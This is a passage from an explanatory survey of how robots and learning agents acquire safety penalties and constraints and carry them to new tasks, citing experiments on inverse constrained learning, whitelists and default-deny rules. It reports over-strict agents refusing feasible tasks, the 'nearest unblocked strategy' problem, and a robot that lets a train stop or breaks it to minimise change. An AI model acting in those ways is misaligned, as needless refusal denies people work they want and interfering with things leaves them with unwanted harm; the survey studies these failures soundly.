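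Then the designers install a better vision system, which represents the floor as 200 separate tiles. The robot pries one up. This used to count as changing the floor from intact to broken, which carried a penalty of 10. Now it counts only as moving a tile. The new system has no "floor" object to break, so the old rule doesn't apply and the penalty is 0, even though neither the floor nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. The approval for moving tiles out of the box may also now extend to the floor tiles.

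Some AI safety researchers call this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things in an agent's model of the world. The floor example is a thought experiment, but a designer could cause a similar problem just by replacing an object detector.

Translating the old concept into the new ones, for instance by defining an intact floor as 200 tiles in their places, restores the penalty for tearing up the whole floor. It doesn't settle how to treat replacing one cracked tile, because the old description never distinguished that from demolition and nobody labeled it separately. A finer description can therefore leave new gaps in coverage even when the translation is right.

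Designers can prepare for this by storing people's judgments with the original camera recordings, not just with the features extracted from those recordings. After an update, they can run the recordings through the new system and check whether each labelled event still gets the same penalty. This would catch a changed penalty for damaging the floor if someone had recorded a robot prying up a tile, but it can't check events that nobody recorded.

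### Training in more varied settings

The most direct remedy for a spurious feature is to collect examples in which it varies independently. The cube experiments offer some evidence. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained image-based rewards on one task at a time and on four tasks together, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one. They also tried adding a reason to each comparison. The table gives accuracy after the colour swap:

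| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks together, with reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Two tasks with opposite colours weren't enough to help with picking, where accuracy stayed at 17 percent. The reward function also receives a description of the task, so it can learn "red when picking, blue when pushing". A designer who varies the colour of fragile objects from house to house could have the same problem if the robot can tell which house it is in. Varying the colour within each house would be safer.

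Sometimes the counterexamples are already in the data but too rare to have much influence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. The Cupid method identified the demonstrations that were causing failures, and a policy trained on the rebalanced data succeeded 84 percent of the time. The experiment tested a policy rather than a penalty, and rebalancing requires some counterexamples, so it would not help if every fragile object in the data were blue.

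Unlabelled examples may also help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used puzzles where the task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. A reward model trained only on puzzles with, say, four fruits probably learned to prefer anything that wasn't a fruit, and it often did no better than chance on other categories. When unlabelled puzzles from the new categories were added to its training, it learned the intended rule. This presumably works only if the same rule is right in both settings, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

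### Asking people for reasons

A person who objects to breaking a blue vase can simply add "because it's fragile". To use such reasons, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues turn the sentence into a vector ψ with a language model, while the reward network turns a recorded movement into a vector φ. They split φ into a part that points along ψ,

(φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and a remainder. In the version that did best with the cubes, training pushes the part along ψ to explain the person's choice and the remainder to contribute equally to both movements.

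This doesn't guarantee that the direction for "larger" represents size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the direction could represent colour and still meet the same requirement. All the cube tests with reasons combined tasks with opposite colours, so the reasons and the variety worked together. Reasons also helped less when the network received size and colour as numbers. In the four-task version of that test, accuracy on pulling was 86 percent with reasons and 91 percent without.

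It may be enough to give reasons for only some labels. When a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, accuracy on picking was 78 percent, compared with 82 percent when all of them did. But a program supplied the reasons in these experiments, and they were always correct. A real person might say "I liked that vase", which could refer to its colour or its fragility.

### Choosing the features

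People can also tell the agent which features matter, or supply better ones. For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, and performance improved greatly. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on. In the scratching task, the network had all the information needed to recognize a scratch but failed to combine it. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

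A good feature may matter only in some situations, such as distance from a stove when the stove is hot. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) proposes keeping the features people chose and learning how context changes each one's effect. Learning this for the stove would still require examples of both hot and cold stoves.

Language models can help choose which features a reward function should depend on. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalizes the reward function if its output changes. In the blue vase example, this would push w_blue to 0, and since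 the weights must add up to 10, w_fragile would become 10. The clear vase would then get the right penalty without anyone labelling it.

The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction only as an extra input. It also had lower regret, which is the gap in true reward between the movement the learned function picked and the best one available. In a test with 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm, regret was 45 percent lower than with the comparison method when the language model chose the features, and 59 percent lower when the choice was perfect.

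When instructions were clear, the language model never left out a relevant feature, but about one in five of the features it marked as relevant wasn't. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed about 9 percent of the relevant ones. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that deleting the features marked irrelevant worked badly when the model made these mistakes, while the noise method worked better. Both methods depend on the language model's estimate of what people usually care about. If the owner collects blue porcelain and doesn't mind about other glassware, colour matters, but the model may well discard it.

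A pretrained model can also score danger directly, but its score may not track how close the hazard is. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined a score of this kind that was not trained on any feedback about the task. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, to compare each frame of a simulated car race with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. The score fell for about 20 steps before the car hit something, but the drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.34 when it was close, too little to distinguish from zero.

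Negating the safe captions made almost no difference, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. The score seems to have measured how closely the picture resembled a racing car on a track, which all the captions roughly described. A car drifting off course looks less like that and is also more likely to crash.

The accident rate wouldn't have revealed this. In a second driving simulator, Tetteh and Fleming used the score to scale a bonus during training. Cars trained without the bonus had a catastrophe rate of 28 percent, and cars trained with it had 19 percent. When they replaced the score with a constant, which contains no information about the road, the rate was 18 percent.

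## Moving a learned penalty to a new task, robot or object

A penalty can be based on the right feature and still fail on a new task because it is the wrong size. Suppose a robot has learned a penalty of 3 points for pushing a box across the rug. On a routine delivery, the robot loses 1 point per move, so it takes a detour of two extra moves and loses 2 points instead of 3. On an urgent delivery, it loses 2.5 points per move. The same detour would lose it 5 points, so it crosses the rug.

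The robot is right to cross the rug if the owner would accept a dirty rug to get an urgent delivery sooner. But if the robot learned the penalty by watching someone take the detour on a routine delivery, it could infer only that the penalty for a dirty rug is more than 2. Penalties of 3, 30 and 300 fit that demonstration equally well, and the fitting method picks one. Approval labels have the same problem, because a person who rejects an action doesn't say how much delay they would accept to avoid it.

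A constraint doesn't depend on this number, but it can stop the robot from doing the task at all:

| Situation | Penalty of 3 | Constraint against crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, detour costs 2 | Goes around | Goes around |
| Urgent delivery, detour costs 5 | Crosses the rug | Goes around |
| Rug runs from wall to wall | Crosses the rug | Can't deliver the box |

A very large penalty works like a constraint if the designer can limit the rewards that tasks offer. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) calculates how large the penalty has to be. If the agent values every action between −M and M, the penalty has to exceed 2M, because a forbidden action could be worth M when the best permitted one is worth −M. If there is no limit on the values, no finite penalty is enough. In one of Balogh's examples, helping someone earns 3 points and harming them carries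 a penalty of 1,000, so harm becomes the better choice once it earns more than 1,003 points before the penalty.

Some limits can't be replaced by a single penalty that works across tasks. Suppose the owner tolerates the robot crossing the rug on at most half of its trips. The best policy within this limit crosses on exactly half, whether the deliveries are routine or urgent. A robot that maximizes reward minus penalty will only mix the two routes if they score the same. That requires a penalty of 2 for routine deliveries and 5 for urgent ones. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that two tasks can share a constraint even though no single penalty makes the right policy optimal in both.

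They also tested penalties in a driving simulator. The demonstrations showed only left and right turns at an intersection, and the new task was to go straight. Cars with a learned penalty usually avoided crashes, which would have reduced their reward anyway, but they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations were much more frequent on the new task than on the demonstrated ones, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The researchers' method, which allows only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, stayed safe. When its planner couldn't find an acceptable policy, the car stopped before the intersection and earned no reward.

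### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward by trial and error. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses an expert's behaviour to infer which constraints the expert was following. If the expert passed up a route with higher reward, the method treats something on that route as off limits.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. The agent first plans a path without constraints. It compares this path with the expert's and forbids a region that only its own path enters. It then plans a new path around that region and repeats these steps until its path matches the expert's. In the room with the rug, the agent would first plan a path straight across the rug, then forbid the rug after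 comparing that path with the person's detour.

An agent can infer constraints from an expert's behaviour only if it knows what the expert was trying to achieve. Many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so most of these methods assume that the reward is known. If the expert took a longer route to fetch a tool and the agent didn't know this, it would infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

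Demonstrations of several tasks can cover more places than demonstrations of one. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues use them to learn constraints that apply whatever the task. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of forbidden regions with a neural network that scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training raises the scores of pairs in the expert's demonstrations and lowers those of pairs the agent's current policy visits. An extra term favours scores close to 1, to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary.

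The researchers trained the network on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from the origin. Moving backwards is easier for the Ant than moving forwards, so they barred it from backing up past −3 on the x axis. The network learned this limit from demonstrations. The researchers then applied the learned limit to a simple point robot with a different task, moving counter-clockwise in a circle, and to an Ant with two of its legs disabled.

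Both robots performed about as well as an expert under the transferred constraint. The researchers also tried two simpler ways of learning the constraint, one of which, adapted from imitation learning, had matched their method on the original Ant. On the new robots, neither simpler method led to any violations, but both earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though violations ended the episode. The constraints they learned apparently forbade far too much. Violation counts alone would not have revealed this problem, and tests on the original Ant would have missed it in the method adapted from imitation learning.

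The transfer was easier because the boundary stayed in the same place. For the point robot, the researchers retrained the network on only the x and y coordinates, since the rest of the Ant's state describes its body. Those coordinates were suitable for a fixed boundary, but not for one that moves, as with the dirty rectangle.

### When the limit depends on the demonstrator's body

A constraint inferred from one robot may also include that robot's physical limitations. A careful driver never hits a tree and never gets so close to one at high speed that a crash is unavoidable. Demonstrations contain neither situation, so a method that infers constraints from them can't distinguish the two and forbids both. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that an idealized version of the method learns the *backward reachable tube*,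 which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves. The size of this set depends on how well the vehicle can turn and brake.

Suppose a heavy robot needs 50 centimetres to stop from full speed and a light one needs 10. A constraint learned from demonstrations with the heavy robot would forbid driving at full speed within 50 centimetres of a vase. The light robot could safely drive at full speed 40 centimetres closer, but the constraint would make it slow down or go around. In some cases, a constraint inferred from one robot may make another robot's task impossible.

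Transfer from a more agile robot to a less agile one can work better. If the demonstrating robot can stop almost instantly, the inferred constraint covers little more than the collision itself. A heavy robot can use that constraint without being overcautious, provided its planner accounts for its braking time. But if the demonstrating robot is only moderately agile, the inferred constraint can be too strict even for a less agile robot.

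Qadri and colleagues used a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle to check what the method learns. They used about 200 demonstrations for an agile version of the car and for one that turned and changed speed less easily. The inferred regions resembled the tubes they had calculated separately, and the less agile car had the larger tube. Their conclusions about transfer come from mathematical analysis; they did not test either car with the constraint learned from the other.

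These results suggest that the Ant with disabled legs was a fairly easy test, since the constraint moved from a more capable body to a less capable one. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers in this field often use agile systems, which make it hard to tell a failure from the states leading up to it. They suggest, but haven't tested, collecting demonstrations from several systems and forbidding only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. With the two robots above, this would reduce the distance from 50 centimetres to 10.

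### Reward corrections and explicit constraints

Training an agent to infer explicit constraints is complicated because it means adjusting the constraint, its weight and the agent's policy together. A simpler method learns a penalty that corrects the known task reward so that the expert's behaviour is optimal. In earlier experiments, this method worked well in the environment where the agent learned the penalty. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods when the environment changes.

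The proven upper bound on the number of samples needed is about 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for explicit constraints as for the correction, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is a factor of 100. The actual difference could be smaller, because these are only upper bounds.

Their main example is a grid of two by five cells with one forbidden cell on the direct path to the goal. The goal is worth 10 points, γ is 0.7, and the learned correction subtracts 3 points for entering the forbidden cell. At the cell where the paths separate, the agent compares two values:

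direct path: −3 + 0.7² · 10 = 1.9

detour: 0.7⁴ · 10 ≈ 2.4

The agent takes the detour, as the expert did. Yue and colleagues then make the goal worth 20 points and the movements in four cells less reliable. The direct path is now worth 6.8 and the detour about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The larger reward alone would have caused this, because the detour would be worth only 4.8 even without the unreliable movements. The correction of 3 no longer keeps the agent out of the cell once the goal is worth slightly more than 12.

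Yue and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A change in rewards or dynamics can make a forbidden action more attractive by more than the margin the correction created, and they show exactly when the agent then chooses that action. Not every change has this effect. In the example, a goal worth 11 would have caused no problem.

For hard constraints, which the agent may not violate for any reward, they prove that an inferred constraint still blocks an action in the new environment if the action is forbidden in both environments and the estimate is accurate enough. But the result doesn't cover actions that are harmful only in the new environment. If the old room had a rug and the new one also has a sheepskin, the agent still has to work out whether the constraint applies to the sheepskin. The constraint can also still apply after the reason for it is gone, as with the box on clean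 wheels.

The guarantee doesn't extend to *soft* constraints, which limit the expected total cost and so allow some violations. With soft constraints, an inferred cost function can become unsafe when the dynamics change. It still has an advantage over a reward correction because changing the task reward doesn't affect how the agent calculates the cost.

Yue and colleagues also examined how much reward the agent loses, because a constraint could ensure safety simply by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. They prove that a transferred constraint gives nearly optimal results if the true constraint stays the same, the dynamics are similar, and the inferred cost function already works well with the new rewards. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps exploring all permitted states.

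Their experiments used four grids. The goal was worth 1 point during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in the four tests, and the chance of a random movement rose from 5 to 10 percent. The reward corrections led to violations in the new environments. With the inferred constraints, violations fell to zero during training and the rewards approached the expert's. In theory, a correction should fail when the goal's value is raised this way, so these tests confirm the theory but don't show how often corrections would fail in ordinary use.

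### Separating the task from everything else

Most of these methods need to know the task reward in advance. *Transferable constraint learning*, which Jang, Song and Park (2023) introduced in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tries to separate the task from the constraint using the demonstrations themselves. It treats the expert's total reward as a sum:

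r = r_task + r_rest

The method first infers a total reward that explains the demonstrations. It then looks for the task reward that explains as much of this behaviour as possible, using only features that the designers marked as relevant to the task. Whatever is left over becomes the constraint. For example, if the only task feature is the distance to the goal, a preference for avoiding the rug becomes part of the constraint.

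For a new task, the designers replace r_task and keep r_rest. They find the highest penalty r_rest gives anywhere in the demonstrations and set it as a limit. The agent then trains a new policy under this limit.

The main test was to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues used 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested the method in 6,000 simulated environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had starting points and goals similar to those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. They also tested the method on 100 curved walls, from which the agent had to keep a certain distance, and on 100 curved surfaces, which it had to wipe with enough pressure.

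The method had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks. With new objects on the tray, it succeeded in up to 89.1 percent of trials and beat the next best method, from Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72 percent. Several other methods had similar success rates when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their rates dropped sharply when the object was new. Jang and colleagues say this is because the constraints those methods learned still contained parts of the original task. In a separate test, they found that the remainder their method learned had almost no correlation with the true task reward.

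They also tried the method on a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm learned to carry a T-shaped one without tilting it too far. This is good evidence that a constraint can carry over to an object that moves differently, as long as the agent can learn a new way to satisfy it. However, the rule was the same for every object. A full glass of water might need a limit much stricter than 15 degrees, and the robot could not learn that from demonstrations with a bar.

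Another weakness is that the designers have to choose the task features. Anything these features can't explain goes into the remainder, including habits that have nothing to do with safety. If the demonstrator always happened to pass the table on the left, the robot could treat this as a constraint. Conversely, if floor type were among the task features, avoiding the rug could become part of the old task reward, which the designers would discard when they gave the robot a new task.

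### Conditions for transferring judgements of harm

Balogh gives a theorem about when judgements of harm carry over exactly from one environment to another. In a simulated world, people ask for water, which may be poisoned, and the agent has two steps to serve them. It can serve the water, replace it or do its own work. The agent scores each action by its immediate effect and by the harm that the agent could still avoid afterwards. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps are left, doing its own work harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it.

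The agent stores these scores in a table with 27 entries, one for each *role*. A role describes an action and its situation without naming the people involved, such as "giving clean water to the person who asked". The theorem says that if the table leads to the right decisions in one world, it does so in every world of the same family, however many people there are. This requires three conditions:

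- Actions with the same role cause the same immediate harm in every world.
- Actions with the same role lead to the same possible sets of choices afterwards.
- The world used to check the table contains every set of choices that occurs in the others. Wherever some harm is unavoidable, the agent can choose between a lesser harm and a worse one.

The agent also has to predict the consequences of its actions correctly and choose only from the actions that the table permits. Balogh checked a table learned with two people on 144,646 state-action pairs in worlds with up to 128 people, and found no case where it permitted an unsafe action. An earlier version that used people's names instead of roles failed with a new person in a quarter to a third of cases.

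The theorem also applies to learned penalties, with features in place of roles. For the rug, the first condition means that "pushing a box across a rug" must be equally harmful in every room. Having clean wheels in only some rooms would violate it. The second condition would fail if the robot could clean the rug after pushing the box in one room but not in another.

Balogh also shows cases where the features leave something out. In one variation, two people can ask for water at the same time, but the roles record only one of the requests. If the agent uses one of its last two steps for its own work, it can serve only one of them, but the old table still permits this. With four people, the table permits 96 unsafe state-action pairs. Another variation limits the water supply, which the roles also leave out, and the table lets the agent give the last clean dose to someone who hadn't asked for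 it.

These conditions are easiest to check in a small simulated world where the designer knows every possible outcome. Balogh supplied the roles by hand and left learning them from differently worded requests to later work.

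## Allowing or forbidding effects never seen in learning

In settings larger than Balogh's, feedback does not establish whether some effects are harmful, so the agent needs a default for them. It can treat these effects as harmless unless it has evidence that they are harmful (*default-allow*), or as forbidden unless it has evidence that they are harmless (*default-deny*).

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted how many possible forbidden areas remain after demonstrations in a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden U-shaped forbidden area. Each cell is either forbidden or not, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible areas. The expert always takes the shortest permitted path, so every cell on that path must be safe and every shorter path must contain at least one forbidden cell. After four demonstrations, the safe cells alone narrow the possibilities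 to 256, and adding the information from shorter paths leaves three. More demonstrations can't narrow these further, because no shorter path passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

In a larger forbidden area, an agent remains uncertain whether most of the inside is forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that it can be certain only about an outer shell as thick as the longest step it can take. Any path to a deeper point has to cross this shell, so the shell alone could explain why the expert stayed away.

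The better default depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Suppose pushing a box over a sheepskin saves two moves, worth one point each, but carries a penalty of 10 points if the owner minds. Allowing it is better on average if the chance that the owner minds is below 20 percent. If the penalty could be 1,000 points, that threshold drops to 0.2 percent. A fixed default doesn't take these differences into account, so default-allow risks false allows when harm is likely or severe, and default-deny risks false denies when harm is unlikely and minor.

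### Forbidding only what the demonstrations single out

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with no constraints and add one only if it makes the expert's behaviour much less surprising. Anwar and colleagues took this method as the starting point for their neural network. It assumes that experts choose somewhat randomly but favour routes with more reward. The probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

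P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. A constraint removes routes from this sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The method picks the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any route that an expert took.

Suppose a house has three routes to the kitchen, with a penalty of 1 point per move. The route over the rug takes 10 moves, the detour takes 14, and a third route, through a study with papers all over the floor, takes 20. Without constraints, the model assigns the rug route a probability of 98 percent and the detour 1.8 percent, but people always take the detour. Forbidding the rug raises the detour's probability to 99.8 percent, and forbidding the study as well would raise it to 100 percent.

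Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the gap between the observed routes and the predicted ones. In this house, the first constraint reduces the gap by about 4 and the second by 0.0025. With their usual threshold of 0.1, the robot would add only the first constraint, so it would learn to avoid the rug but could still drive through the study.

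This does no harm as long as the detour is open. But if someone leaves a pram in the hallway, the best route the robot's constraints still permit runs over the papers. The main objection to default-allow is that a planner chooses the best plan nobody has ruled out, so a new prohibition may just move it to the next harmful plan. Some AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem.

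A milder example comes from the experiments, where agents had to get from the bottom left corner of a 9 by 9 grid to the bottom right. After 100 demonstrations, the method had found a forbidden type of ground, a forbidden action and forbidden cells, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. If the learned constraints were then given to an agent with a goal in the upper left, it might make the forbidden move immediately.

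Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide and learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three clear ones. The missed cells hardly mattered for this walk because the marked ones already made people unlikely to reach them, but they could matter for a walk from another side of the room.

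Lowering the threshold catches more real constraints but also adds more false ones. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints in the grid fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of them were false. If the designer doesn't limit the size of the constraint, forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated always gives the best fit. The same likelihood calculation can therefore lead to default-allow or default-deny, depending on the threshold or, in the version that Liu and colleagues describe, on a term that penalizes large sets of constraints.

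The method can also miss a harm because it can't add a constraint that any demonstration violates. If one demonstrator in a hundred cuts across the rug, the robot may never learn to avoid the rug.

### Whitelists of permitted changes

A *whitelist* is a list of changes that an agent may cause. The agent learns it from examples of acceptable behaviour and gets a penalty for any other change. It divides its surroundings into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. Suppose it assigns an object a 90 percent probability of being a vase before a collision and 10 percent afterwards, with the rest on "shards" each time. If "vase to shards" isn't on the list, the penalty is proportional to the 80 percentage points that moved between the classes. The list can still permit the opposite change, such as mending a vase.

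One test used 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 by 5 cells, with varying amounts of noise in the agent's recognition of objects. An ordinary learning agent, with no penalty for breakage, broke more than 80 objects. At moderate noise levels, an agent with a whitelist broke none and finished every world. At the highest noise levels, it failed in up to 10 of the 100 worlds.

Every object in this test belonged to a class the agent already had. The agent must classify a sheepskin before it can apply the rule. If it classifies the sheepskin as a rug, "clean rug to dirty rug" is not on the list, so the robot drives around it. If it classifies the sheepskin as a doormat, "clean doormat to dirty doormat" is probably on the list, so the robot drives over it. A single recognition mistake can therefore make a default-deny rule allow an effect it should forbid.

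The rule also misses harm that doesn't change an object's class. For example, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive may destroy the photographs stored on it, but the object would still be classed as a hard drive.

A proposed variant replaces classes with points in a learned space, where similar objects lie close together. For a change from z₁ to z₂, the penalty is the distance to the most similar permitted change:

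min [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)]

The minimum is over all pairs of start and end points on the whitelist. Dirtying a sheepskin then gets a small penalty if sheepskins are close to doormats in this space, and a larger one if they aren't. The penalty for unseen effects therefore varies by degree, but how well this works depends on whether the learned distances match what people care about. The distances could easily depend more on colour than on how hard something is to clean.

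### Locking every feature of unknown status

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies default-deny to features instead of classes. The agent may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones. It doesn't know whether the user minds changes to the rest, so it treats them as locked until the user says they are free.

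Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve moving a box, which might contain something fragile, or opening a door. The robot finds its plan with a linear program, a standard way of maximizing a weighted sum under limits. If x(s, a) is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting slightly less, the program is

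maximize Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Further conditions make the visits consistent with how actions move the robot from state to state.

This approach handles some new objects better than a whitelist does. If the designer adds a feature for whether the sheepskin is clean, that feature starts out unknown and the robot leaves the sheepskin alone, whether it resembles a rug or a doormat. But the program can't lock any feature of the sheepskin if the state doesn't include one.

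Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the consequences of its actions, and their basic method treats each feature as either entirely free or entirely locked. An owner might let the robot nudge a box but not carry it into the next room. If a single feature represents the box's position, locking it forbids the nudge, while freeing it also allows the robot to carry the box into the next room.

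### Staying within mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

The driving study by Lindner and colleagues, in which a car learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight, used a third form of default-deny. Each demonstrated policy πᵢ has a list of expected feature totals, f(πᵢ), such as how much time the car spends too close to others. The car may use any policy π whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

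S = { π : f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1 }

S is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. With one feature, S is an interval. If two drivers average 100 and 120 km/h on a motorway, the car is allowed to average any speed in that range. This forbids an average of 60, which would be sensible in a town but dangerous on a motorway.

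By the safety theorem, every policy in S satisfies the true constraints if the demonstrations do. Each constraint limits an expected cost, and the theorem requires this cost to be a weighted sum of the features. The expected cost of a mixture of demonstrations is then the same mixture of their expected costs, so it can't exceed a limit that they all meet.

Lindner and colleagues show as a corollary that no larger set has this guarantee. For any policy outside S, they can construct tasks and constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal but that policy is unsafe. The demonstrations cannot rule this case out without further assumptions. The agent in effect prepares for the worst constraint that fits the demonstrations, as worst-case planning prepares for the worst penalty.

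The guarantee depends on having the right features. A car that spends half its time at 220 km/h and half standing still also averages 110 km/h. If average speed is the only feature, this policy is in S. The theorem doesn't apply, because a limit of 130 km/h at every moment isn't a weighted sum of average speed. Adding a feature for time spent above 130 km/h solves the problem, since that time is zero in every demonstration and so in every mixture of them.

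Lindner and colleagues tested the method in 10 by 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. The method stayed safe when they changed the goals or removed the random movements present during learning. Methods that learned a penalty violated the constraints even when neither changed. As the number of demonstrations grew, the method's reward approached that of the best safe policy.

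A much simpler approach did equally well until the movements changed. It stored the demonstrated policies and picked the one with the highest reward on the new task. When the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, a mixture earns an average of the demonstrations' rewards, so it can't beat the best of them. This supports Kim and colleagues' objection that the method largely replays old behaviour and could do very badly on a new task.

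The objection applies less to the driving tests, where picking a stored policy did much worse on the new task than the mixture method. The tests also moved the car from traffic with very defensive drivers to traffic with very aggressive ones. The stored policies became unsafe, while the mixture method stayed safe because it recalculates the feature totals in the new traffic. The mixture method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards.

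### What refusal costs

A default-deny rule, which forbids any effect not known to be allowed, can leave an agent with no way to do its task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an example in which a robot must turn off a switch, but every route to it changes something the robot doesn't know it may change. The robot could stay where it is without breaking any rule, but the switch would stay on. The paper therefore defines a safe policy as one that reaches the goal as well as obeying the rules, and lets the robot ask whether it may change a feature before doing so.

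One of their examples gives an idea of how much each default can cost. There are two routes, and both change feature 1. The first also changes feature 2, and the second also changes feature 3. The chance that the user accepts a change is 50 percent for feature 1 and 60 percent for each of the others, independently. An acceptable route exists if feature 1 is free and at least one of the others is too:

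0.5 · (1 − 0.4 · 0.4) = 0.42

If the robot can't ask, it gives up every time under default-deny, although in 42 percent of cases it could have done the task without changing anything the user wanted left alone. Under default-allow, it takes one of the routes and has a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.5 · 0.6) of making an unwanted change. Neither default works well here, and a single answer about feature 1 would help a great deal.

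Giving up isn't always safe either. The car in Lindner and colleagues' work could stop before the intersection without harm, but stopping on a level crossing would be dangerous.

An agent with a strict default may also refuse to do something people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a toy train that stops after 10 time steps unless it gets a new battery. People wanted the train to keep running, but the robot's instructions mentioned only a door it had to reach. A robot penalized for any difference from the starting state treated changing the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. Even when the instructions mentioned the train, the robot changed the battery only if the penalty had a small weight.

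The same kind of penalty can make a robot interfere with changes that it didn't cause. In another test, where the train ran without batteries, the robot immediately broke the train so that its position would stop changing. Whitelists can also give an agent a reason to stop people's own actions, if those actions count as changes that aren't on the list. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes part of the problem, but the agent would still count people's reactions to its behaviour as side effects.

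### Learning a less strict constraint from several tasks

Kim and colleagues explain why constraints learned from one task are often too strict. Their method trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalize that policy as much as possible compared with the expert, and repeats. Training usually keeps some randomness in the policy, so the policy occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates the policy from the expert therefore forbids every state the expert didn't visit, including harmless ones.

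Their remedy is to train one constraint on several tasks with different rewards. The constraint must keep every expert's behaviour within the limit, so each additional task can reduce how much of the room is forbidden. If one person walks past the bookcase to the window and another walks past the sofa to the door, the constraint must allow both paths.

One experiment used the simulated Ant robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. Each of the ten tasks had a goal in the rightmost column. A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls, and the robot matched the experts' rewards and violations.

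Learning ten separate constraints and combining them didn't work, whether by averaging them or by taking the strictest value for each cell. This makes sense if each constraint forbids the cells its expert didn't visit. A cell that only one expert visited would be allowed by one constraint and forbidden by the other nine, so both ways of combining them would forbid it.

The reported results cover only the ten tasks the robot learned from, so the evidence about new tasks is indirect. Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the constraint should carry over. The first guarantees that the agent recovers the constraint exactly, but it requires as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert can get. For a robot with 225 positions and four moves, that would be 900 experts.

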